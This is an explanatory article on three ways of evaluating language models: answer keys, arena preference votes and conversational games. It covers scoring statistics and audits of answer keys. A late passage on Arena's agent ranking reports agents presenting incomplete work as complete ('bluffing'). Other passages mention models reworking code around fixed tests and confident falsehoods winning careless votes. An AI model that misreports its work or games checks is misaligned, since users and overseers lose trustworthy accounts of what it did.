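# Reference answers, preference votes and interactive play: three ways to evaluate language models

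## Three ways to test a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do tools that write software for programmers. An evaluation is a set of tasks used to test how well a model does something. People usually call an evaluation a benchmark when it is public and many groups run it on many models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators rely on them to decide what the model is fit for.

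No test measures an ability such as reasoning directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer. The benchmark can fail to measure reasoning well if the word problems are a poor sample of it or if exact matching is a poor way to score it.

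Testers choose their tasks and metrics in three main ways. Reference-based evaluation scores a model's output on each question, called an item, using an answer or a fixed checker prepared in advance. Preference-based evaluation ranks models by which of two replies people choose. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote on replies from anonymous models. Interaction-based evaluation scores a model on whether it reaches a goal over several turns, where later turns depend on its earlier moves. Much of this work uses conversational games, and a group at the University of Potsdam maintains clembench, one of the longest-running collections of them.

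Research benchmarks rely heavily on reference answers. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 13.0% used human ratings. NIST, the US standards agency, also focuses on automated benchmarks in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose. In *GameEval*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2023) sorted existing methods into reference-based and preference-based, and proposed conversational games as an alternative to both. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) made the same case for clembench at greater length in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*.

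### The word "ugly", tested three ways

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has command of the English word "ugly".

A reference-based item might ask whether "distant", "unattractive", "careful" or "loud" is closest in meaning to "ugly". A program compares the model's choice with the answer key, "unattractive", and records a one for a match or a zero otherwise. Every model gets the same question in the same form. A correct answer is some evidence that the model can recognise a synonym, but a quarter of blind guesses would also be correct, which is one reason testers use many items.

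On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask the questions. Suppose a visitor asks for an explanation of "ugly" that would suit a child learning English. Two anonymous models reply side by side. One gives a dictionary definition. The other gives a plainer definition, mentions the ugly duckling and adds that the word hurts when you say it about a person. After she votes for the second reply, the site shows her the models' names. She could also have called a tie, rejected both, or kept chatting until she had a favourite. This method doesn't require anyone to write a correct answer beforehand. Her vote reflects tact, length and tone as well as accuracy, and the record doesn't show how much each one counted.

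Taboo is a party game in which one player describes a word to a partner without saying the word itself or any of several related words on a card. For "ugly", Schlangen and colleagues use a card that bans "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive", so the player may not use the correct answer to the multiple-choice item. In one game they reproduce, Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, plays both roles, which is known as self-play. A program called the game master explains the rules to each player in turn, checks each move and passes it on. The describer's clue is that the thing does not please the eye and often makes a bad impression. The guesser, who sees only the clue, answers "eyesore". The game master reports that the guess is wrong and asks for another clue. In the paper's constructed version with two human players, the describer then explains that the word names a quality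 of a person or thing, not a nuisance, and the partner guesses it.

*clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023) scores a round of Taboo as 100/*n*, where *n* is the number of guesses the pair needed, or as zero if all three guesses fail. Guessing "ugly" correctly on the second try therefore earns 50.

The second clue sets the game apart because its quality depends on what the partner has just said, which here was "eyesore". If the partner had said "monster", a good clue would have been different, and no tester could have written it in advance. To succeed, the model has to know the word, obey the ban, keep to the required format and work out what its partner misunderstood, all in one conversation. However, testers cannot tell from a low score which of these went wrong, or even which player was at fault, since, as Chalamalasetti and colleagues point out, the scores typically belong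 to the pair.

### Where the input comes from, and what decides success

The three approaches differ in where the model's input comes from and what decides success. A tester may fix the input in advance, a user may bring it, or the model's own earlier moves may produce it. An answer key, a person's choice or a rule about the goal may decide success. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies benchmarks more simply, by whether the questions are static or live and whether the verdict rests on ground truth or on human preference, real or approximated. Taboo does not fit neatly into that classification, because its opening is static and everything after it depends on what the players say.

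The synonym item has a fixed input and is scored against an answer key. In the vote, a user supplies the input and a person's choice decides the result. In Taboo, the input depends on the model's own earlier moves, and a rule about the goal decides the result. Many tests combine these types of input and scoring differently, and for those the labels alone can mislead.

SWE-bench Verified is the most familiar mixture of interactive testing and reference answers. Brand and Denain describe it as 500 problems taken from real Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a description of the fault, the project's code, a set of tools and a limit on how much text it may use. It then works as an agent, reading files, running commands, looking at the results and trying again. The benchmark is interactive because what the model sees at each step depends on what it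 did before, but the project's own tests, which existed before the model began, decide the result. These fixed tests can reject good work, as an answer key can in a quiz. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group, which runs the benchmark, has to tell models to leave the tests alone because a model might otherwise reorganise the code in a way that is conceptually right but still fails.

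The evaluation group METR kept the models' work the same and changed only how success was judged. It asked four maintainers of three of the projects, which account for 95 of the 500 problems, to review patches that earlier runs of the benchmark had produced. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many patches that had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

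GDPval, a benchmark of office work, has people compare answers to fixed tasks. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each of which calls for something like a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human professional, and ranks them. *GDPval* (2025) explains that the benchmark uses this method because such work is too complex to grade easily by machine. In other benchmarks with fixed questions, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a language model judges the answers instead of an expert. This LLM judge imitates a person's choice, so the quality of its verdicts depends on how closely they match the ones people would give.

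The number of turns in a test is not a reliable sign of which type it is. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) discusses Multi-IF, a benchmark that gives the model several instructions one after another. Multi-IF is still a reference-based test, because the instructions are all written beforehand and don't depend on the model's replies.

The distinction between an answer key and a rule about the goal is less clear than advocates of games suggest. Hakimov and colleagues, who also belong to the Potsdam group, call game-based evaluation reference-free because success means reaching a goal state under formal rules, not matching a stored answer. But the game master in Taboo compares the final guess with a stored word, and in clembench's drawing game, where one player dictates a picture to another, the score measures how closely the copy matches the original.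 These games need a reference for the outcome but not for the moves along the way, which saves work because nobody has to write a reference clue for every word and every wrong guess.

A formal goal rule is also only as precise as the program that applies it. Schlangen and colleagues print a full set of Taboo instructions that also bans parts and variants of the listed words. Read strictly, this bans "pleasing", which is part of the listed word "displeasing", but the game master accepted a clue for "ugly" that contained "pleasing".

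Interactive tests can also include people. Schlangen's *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023), which laid the groundwork for clembench, describes live play with human partners as the most informative way to evaluate an interactive system. Self-play replaces the human partner with a model, which makes the test easier to run but doesn't show whether anyone else would understand the clues that a model understands from itself.

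### Five terms for judging a test

A test is valid to the extent that its score supports the claim someone draws from it. A high score on synonym items is evidence that a model recognises synonyms, but much weaker evidence that it can explain words to children. Automation threatens validity because it favours what a machine can easily score over what the tester wanted to know, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes.

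Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the use it is meant to predict. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) distinguishes realistic content from realistic style, and a test can have either without the other. A multiple-choice synonym question has realistic content, because people ask chatbots for synonyms, but its style is unrealistic, because they seldom supply four options with one correct. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

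A test is repeatable if a second tester who runs it on the same model gets the same result, within a known margin.

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling an answer that the tester thinks it worked out. NAAIMES adds that training a model on a benchmark's format alone can raise its score.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. They count a test as saturated only if the leading models' scores are statistically level and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. Leading models with similarly low scores are a case of what the researchers call stagnation, and the same test may separate a better generation of models.

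### What the advocates of games claim

Schlangen and colleagues compiled a table of the properties that earlier work had claimed for each approach. Five of these properties are listed below. "Game-based" refers to the kind of interaction-based evaluation that the researchers use.

| Feature | Reference-based | Preference-based | Game-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what the test covers | yes | no | yes |
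| Replicable | yes | no | yes |
| Number of turns | one | one or more | one or more |
| Matching versions in text and in text with images | no | no | yes |
| Cost of running the benchmark on a model | fixed | open | fixed |

This table comes from a group that builds a game-based benchmark and did some of the earlier work. Its entries are claims to test, and the mixed cases already cast doubt on a few of them.

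Preference-based evaluation gets a "no" for control because visitors to an arena type whatever they like. That entry is accurate for LM Arena but less accurate for preference-based evaluation in general. GDPval uses fixed tasks and still has people judge the answers, so a tester can use human judgement without giving up control over the input.

The entries for turns have a similar weakness. SWE-bench Verified grades against fixed tests but runs over many steps. Voters may chat for as long as they like, but the conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on a single exchange. The Potsdam group built matching picture versions of some of its games, but the writer of a synonym quiz could do the same.

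The claim of replicability is stronger, though Schlangen and colleagues note that a run of games can be repeated only as long as the company behind a model leaves the model unchanged. This is also true of a quiz. The contrast in cost is sound too. A set of games or questions has an end, whereas an arena's estimate of a model keeps improving as long as votes come in, so there is no natural point to stop paying for them.

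Hakimov and colleagues also argue that fixed benchmarks are expensive to extend, prone to leaking into training data and quick to saturate, and that games avoid these problems because a program can generate new instances. Chalamalasetti and colleagues make the more careful claim about leakage that a model is unlikely to have encountered the particular instance, even if it has encountered the game. This qualification matters more now because researchers have since used clembench's own software to train models on dialogue games. A model trained this way could have had a great deal of practice at Taboo, even if it has never had to describe the word it is given.

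## The case for fixed reference answers

Checking an output against a reference is difficult because a model can put a right answer in many different words. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop the widely used benchmarking program LM Evaluation Harness, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). They point out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the tester is trying to evaluate.

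### Turning an output into a score

One way around the problem is to have the model choose from a list of answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester gives the model the question followed by each option separately, and a program multiplies the probabilities of that option's tokens (in practice, it adds their logarithms). The option with the highest result counts as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method works even on models that haven't been trained to follow instructions.

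Multiplying token probabilities puts long options at a disadvantage. In an invented example for the "ugly" synonym question, the model gives "loud", a single token, a probability of 5%. "Unattractive" is split into three tokens with probabilities of 8%, 45% and 75%, which multiply to 2.7%. "Loud" has the higher probability, so the model gets a zero. Testers can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of the product by the number of tokens, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. "Loud" then stays at 5%, "unattractive" rises to 30%, and the model gets the item right.

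Many companies do not disclose these probabilities, so testers have to score the text the model writes. For exact matching, a program finds the answer in the reply, often by looking for a set phrase such as "the answer is". It then normalises the answer, for instance by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation, and checks whether the result is identical to the reference. This works well for numbers and names, but a right answer in an unexpected format scores zero.

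Before language models became good enough to grade text, researchers often scored longer outputs by counting the words they shared with a reference answer. BLEU, introduced for machine translation in 2002, is the best known of these metrics. It calculates what share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short.

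Word overlap is a poor guide to whether a computer program works, since two programs can do the same job while sharing hardly a line of code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested programs by running them. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the code on a given input and checks the result, and a solution must pass every test for its problem. The paper also reports that the BLEU scores of its model's working and broken solutions overlapped heavily.

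HumanEval popularised a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. To estimate it, the tester generates *n* attempts, counts the *c* that pass, and calculates 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* all fail. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing *k*.

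The newest method again uses a language model as the grader, but for an easier task. The LLM judge receives the question, the reference and the reply, and checks only whether the reply matches the reference.

These methods can disagree about a single reply. Suppose the tester removes the four options and asks for a word that means the same as "ugly", keeping "unattractive" as the reference. The model replies "Unsightly." The exact-match program ignores the capital and the full stop, but gives a zero because the words differ. A judge given the reference would very probably give a one. The result can also change in the other direction. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, on which DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but gave a wrong answer without the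 options.

### The margin of error

A score also depends on which questions the tester happened to include. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample of all those the tester could have asked. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. A model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points and a margin of about 2.5 points either way. On a test the size of HumanEval, the same score would have a margin of about 6 points.

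The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone when the models answer separate sets of items. If each scores around 80% on its own set of 1,000 items, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.5 points. If both answer the same items, the tester can subtract their scores item by item. This removes some of the chance variation in which items were selected, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. With a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the margin falls back to 2.5 points without any additional items.

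The simple formula understates the standard error when items come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has several questions on each passage, so a model that misreads one passage can lose several items at once. After allowing for this, Miller found a standard error three times as large. Leaderboards seldom show these margins of error. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them, re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

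### What builders of fixed tests say for them

With fixed items, the tester decides what the test covers. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used this freedom more systematically than most. They first listed the uses a language model might have and the qualities people might want from it, such as accuracy, fairness and resistance to misspelt input. They then chose 16 core uses and 7 kinds of measurement, covered 98 of the 112 combinations, and published a list of what was missing. An arena's operators can sort the questions visitors submit, but they can't make visitors submit questions that fill the gaps.

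Control also lets a tester change one thing and leave the rest alone. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia answered 72.6% correctly. When Liang and colleagues introduced small disturbances such as typos, its accuracy dropped to 38.9%. The stories and the reference answers had not changed, so the disturbances must have caused the drop.

Another advantage is that every model answers the same questions. Liang and colleagues found that before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. Two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early model from Anthropic, had no dataset in common in their original publications. HELM raised the average to 96.0% across 30 models, all prompted in the same style.

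Giving every model the same prompt isn't necessarily fair, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common formats. In one, the program compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full answers. In the other, it presented each question as multiple choice with lettered answers. On the easier questions, GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% in the first format and 26.5% in the second, about what guessing would give. On the harder questions, Mixtral-8x7B did better in the lettered format, scoring 81.3% compared with 56.7% in the first. A tester who used only the lettered format might have concluded that GPT-NeoX had learned no science.

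The same episode shows why it helps when testers can trace errors. Biderman and colleagues read GPT-NeoX's outputs and found that it was failing to follow the format. They could do this because their software can save the output and score for every item. HELM's builders also published all their prompts and outputs, so anyone who doubts a HELM score can look up the questions behind it. A researcher can learn much less from a vote for the better explanation of "ugly".

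Fixed tests also let researchers compare models across years. A laboratory can run the HumanEval problems from 2021 on a model it finished last week. But the scoring code has to stay fixed too. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison of three implementations of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in which the scores differed widely and even the ranking of the models changed.

The fullest recent defence is Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt describes the method as "one simple trick": researchers split their data in two, train however they like on one part, and rank their models on the other. He reports critics' complaints that this encourages gaming and narrow research, and that results transfer poorly to the real world, but still credits benchmarks with driving progress in machine learning. A benchmark can drive progress if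 it ranks models correctly, even when the scores are inaccurate. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds evidence from outside language modelling, citing the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared for predicting protein structures as the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research. Proteins are a favourable case because a laboratory can measure their structures, while much of what people ask a chatbot for has no such answer.

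### Tasks with many good answers

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests going to see a film. The reference reply declines and proposes something more active, while the model's reply is enthusiastic and mentions a new film about Turing. Either would do in a real conversation, but they share no words, so the model's BLEU score is zero.

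To find out how often this happens, they asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5. There were five replies to each of 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, an operating system. On Twitter, the best overlap score correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings. On Ubuntu, no metric correlated significantly with them. When the researchers split the volunteers into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so people largely agreed on what a good reply was. Forty conversations is a small sample and the dialogue systems were primitive by present standards, but *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) still cites the finding as the reason to look elsewhere for a measure of open conversation.

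Multiple choice avoids the difficulty by supplying the wording, but this changes the task. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without ever seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, where a guess has a 10% chance, it was right 41% of the time. On GoldenSwag, which other researchers had filtered to remove such shortcuts, it reached 93%. These results show that the options alone reveal a good deal about the answer, though they don't prove that ordinary models take the shortcuts when they can see the question.

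Defenders of reference answers can now reply that overlap and multiple choice were never the only ways to use a reference. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model answers freely and an LLM judge compares the answer with the reference. They first tried it on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check. They measured agreement with that program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

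| Way of grading | Agreement with the rule-based check |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge, with the reference | 0.98 |
| A much smaller model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters), with the reference | 0.97 |

The reference evidently matters more than the size of the judge. Human graders then marked 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent models given the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The free-form questions were also harder. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20%, and the best model tested got 60%.

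This answers the objection well, but mainly for questions with one right answer that people might word differently, such as the synonym for "ugly". Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions because they were too vague without the options or had several right answers, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They exclude translation and summarising from the method's scope, and did not test whether a model could fool the judge, for example by giving several answers at once.

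Executable checks handle some of the remaining cases. A unit test accepts any program that behaves correctly, even one the test's writer didn't anticipate, and the same approach works wherever checking an answer is easier than listing all the correct ones. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a graph, a network of points and lines, containing a loop. A program can easily look for a loop, but comparing the graph with a stored one can be very hard. Such checks need a clear pass or fail, so pass@*k* suits code but not the comments that explain it, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). They can also pass work that an expert would reject, as the maintainers' review of SWE-bench Verified patches showed. The objection still holds for tasks such as explaining "ugly" in a way that suits a child, for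 which nobody has a unit test.

### Errors in the answer key

A reference answer is useful only if it is correct. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-examine 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the exam's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key named that option. More than 9% of the sample failed at least one check. After weighting the results by subject size, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

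Many of the faults look like copying errors. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. A logic question marks one formula right and another wrong, although they differ only by a redundant pair of brackets. Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions examined, including one whose answer key gives sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

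Gema and colleagues report that removing the faulty questions changes the ranking of models. In virology, Llama-3.1-405B rose from 16th place to first, but the earlier ranking covers a large field and the later one only ten leading models, several of which tied for first. Only 43 of the 100 questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models were three questions apart on them. By Miller's formula, a score of 90% on 43 questions has a margin of 9 points, so the new order is mostly noise. But the scores themselves rose from below 60% to around 90%, which is far too much to be noise.

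Random errors in the reference answers would do little harm to a ranking. Suppose a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong and a right answer never matches a wrong reference. A model that deserves a score of *p* then gets about *p*(1 − *e*). With *e* at 6.5%, models that deserve 90% and 85% get about 84% and 79.5%, so the better one stays ahead. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for a benchmark is to collect a single label for each item and accept the errors. The effort of getting a second label is better used to label another item.

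MMLU's errors are spread unevenly, as virology shows, and the arithmetic also fails if a model has memorised the faulty keys. Still, an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, which has a much larger share of doubtful questions, suggests that rankings can survive a bad key. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of the exam, which was designed to be too hard for the models of its day. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 (some only in the worked solution) and could not settle the other 689. On the corrected exam, seven leading models scored between 8 and 12 points higher, and their order did not change.

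Wrong reference answers do the most harm when models score near the top of the scale, where a user wants to know whether a model is reliable. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks that most researchers considered finished. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found that the share of faulty questions was higher than the best models' error rate. But some of the models' remaining mistakes were real. One question described someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee, most of the models they tried in January 2025 wrongly chose the pen.

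The obvious remedy is therefore to audit the answer keys, which has become easier. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several models and checked by hand only those that at least one model got wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model that estimates item difficulty and language models' ability together, so that items with odd patterns of right and wrong answers stand out. Of the items they flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. They also found that later benchmarks had copied questions from earlier ones without correcting the errors, so the copies may stay wrong even after the original is corrected.

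Executable checks also need auditing. An automatic audit in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, and the benchmark's builders confirmed them. Some of the defects made a task impossible to solve. All these audits work best when the models consulted disagree with the key or with one another. If every model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, Vendrow and colleagues' method misses the error.

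## The case for human preference votes

An arena evaluates models by human votes, so nobody has to write or audit an answer key. Different people vote on different questions, and the arena needs a statistical model to turn their votes into a ranking.

### From one vote to a ranking

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, doesn't suggest questions, so the visitor who wanted the word "ugly" explained to a child typed her own. The site chose the two models and asked her only to compare their replies. Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores out of ten because they could not expect a crowd of strangers to apply the same scoring standard.

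Arena counts a visitor's vote only if the visitor doesn't know which models she is judging. According to its *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking, and neither do votes in a separate mode where visitors pick the models themselves. Some of the models are unreleased, and developers can enter several private variants under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examines this practice.

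Arena then fits the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, to all the votes together. Each language model gets a score. If model A has the score *a* and model B the score *b*, the chance that A wins a vote between them is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give 50%. To find the scores, a program uses maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula assigns a probability to each vote that people actually cast, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record. The program looks for the scores that make it as large as possible. In practice it maximises the logarithm, which is a sum over the votes:

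Σ [*h* log *p* + (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the first model wins, and *h* is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so it also gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 60 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 both times, and the scoring formula multiplies them to get 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that A beats C, even if no visitor has compared A with C. An arena with 427 models has about 91,000 possible pairs, so it depends on this kind of inference. The formula assumes that if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. If they preferred C to A, no set of three scores could reproduce all three results. Chiang and colleagues calculate margins of error with a method that remains valid when the formula is wrong, but the scores are then only the best available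 approximation.

A surprising vote changes the fit more than an expected one. When the formula gives the favourite a 91% chance of winning, a win for the underdog shifts the gap between their scores about ten times as much as a win for the favourite.

The Bradley–Terry formula has only two outcomes, so ties must either be counted as half a win for each side, by setting *h* to ½, or be dropped. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) counted them as half-wins when they analysed Arena's data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, but left out the votes that rejected both replies. If A wins 20 votes, loses 10 and ties 30, its win rate is 58% (35 of 60) when ties count as half-wins and 67% (20 of 30) when they are dropped.

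Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, count the handling of ties among the main challenges in ranking chatbots. The Rao–Kupper model, an extension of Bradley–Terry from 1967, predicts ties directly. It adds a number *t*, at least 1, that makes winning harder for both sides:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + *t* e^(*b* − *a*))

Swapping *a* and *b* gives the chance that B wins, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. When *t* is 2, two equally strong models each win a third of the votes and tie on the other third. Even this formula treats a tie mainly as a sign that two models are close in strength, but a voter may call a tie because the question was so easy that almost any model would have answered it.

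### What a gap in the ratings means

Leaderboards stretch the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a convention taken from chess. With a gap of *d* points, the higher-rated model's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) publishes rested on 9,241,799 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place with 1,527 points. The formula gives it these chances against four of the models below it:

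| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Gap | Chance that Gemini 4 Carbon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd place) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (15th place) | 1,493 | 34 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

A customer who chooses the first model over the second for its rank is therefore relying on a difference that would show up in about one vote in a hundred. Arena lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at a hundredth of the leader's price, yet it would win more than a third of its contests against the leader.

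Arena also publishes a range of ranks for each model. As Arena explains, a model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole margin of error lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is the number of models, including itself, whose margins reach above the bottom of its own. Two models whose ranges overlap are tied.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's score wouldn't change any predictions, so a score of 1,527 doesn't measure how satisfied the voters are. If voters became equally stricter with every model, no score would fall. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that standards have risen. It relies on the fact that many models on the site are fixed versions, which a changing public has judged over many months.

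### Questions that nobody wrote in advance

Chiang and colleagues built the arena because it is hard to establish a correct answer for many complex tasks, and some have no correct answer. The woman who asked about "ugly" knows why she wanted the explanation, so she can judge whether a reply suits her purpose. The writer of an answer key would have to guess her purpose.

They also argue that visitors ask fresh questions that resemble real use, since the site gives people free access to models they might otherwise have to pay for. A program sorted the questions into 600 topics, from poetry to medicine, and the largest held only about 1%. Some topics separated models much better than others. On 30 questions about programming games in Python, an LLM judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, 97% of the time. On 30 questions about films, the figure was 53%. A ranking therefore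 depends on the mix of questions visitors ask.

Voters are careful enough to agree with experts most of the time. Chiang and colleagues took 160 contests from each of two pairings of models and gave them to graduate students at Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each and checked the facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time, so some of the disagreement came from questions on which either reply was defensible. The researchers attributed most of the remaining difference to voters who overlooked factual errors.

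Careless votes do limited harm if they are random, as do random errors in an answer key. They pull every win rate towards 50% without changing the models' order. The experts' results fit this pattern: voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. But voters may not overlook errors at random. A model that writes confident falsehoods gains from every voter who fails to check, and more votes won't correct that. Arena (2026) acknowledged the problem to some extent in July 2026 by introducing a second leaderboard that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

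Arena now makes a broader case for itself than its founders did. In its FAQ, it describes its voters as a global community that includes students, developers and everyday users, and argues that the best evaluations draw on both lived experience and expert opinion. It also stresses openness. In December 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released the program that calculates its leaderboards, and it publishes part of its data. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations, but not the votes that Arena keeps private.

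### Ranking agents without a contest

A visitor can compare two replies in a minute or so, but comparing two agents that have each spent an hour building a website takes much longer, and few people would do it unpaid. So in June 2026 Arena (2026) began to rank agents by having each visitor give a job to one agent instead, whose main model the site has picked at random and doesn't name. That model selects which tools to use, such as web search or a command line. In one week people submitted 160,480 tasks, and writing code was the largest category at 17.5%.

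Since November the ranking has combined four signals, which Arena (2026) defines as follows:

- *Task completion* is how often users confirm that a task is done.
- *Praise versus complaint* is how often users' messages contain more praise than complaint.
- *Steerability* is how often the agent's next response is satisfactory after a user corrects it.
- *Bash reliability* is how quickly the agent gets back to a working command after making a mistake on the command line.

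For each of the four signals, Arena calculates the difference between a model's average result and that of the average model. The mean of these differences is the model's "net improvement". If users confirmed 60% of tasks with one model and 50% with the average model, the first model's difference on that signal would be 10 points. Arena calls the method causal tracing. It is causal in the sense that users are assigned models at random, so a model can't score well merely because it attracts easier jobs.

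Random assignment protects some signals from bias better than others. Every model starts with a similar mix of tasks, but steerability is measured only when a user corrects the agent. A model that seldom makes mistakes may be corrected mainly on the hardest tasks, which would lower its score. Users can also confirm a task that isn't finished. Arena's analysts found agents that presented incomplete work as complete, which they call "bluffing", and Arena now tracks such failures in a separate index.

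The result is only partly preference-based evaluation. The tasks come from users, as in the chat arena, but the agent works over many steps, as in interaction-based evaluation. Three of the signals depend on how a person reacts and the fourth on whether commands run, so nobody compares two pieces of work directly. A strong newcomer can also lower a model's score by raising the average, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Arena has since shown Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.35% above the average model, but that figure applies only to the set of models it was competing with.

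### What wins a vote

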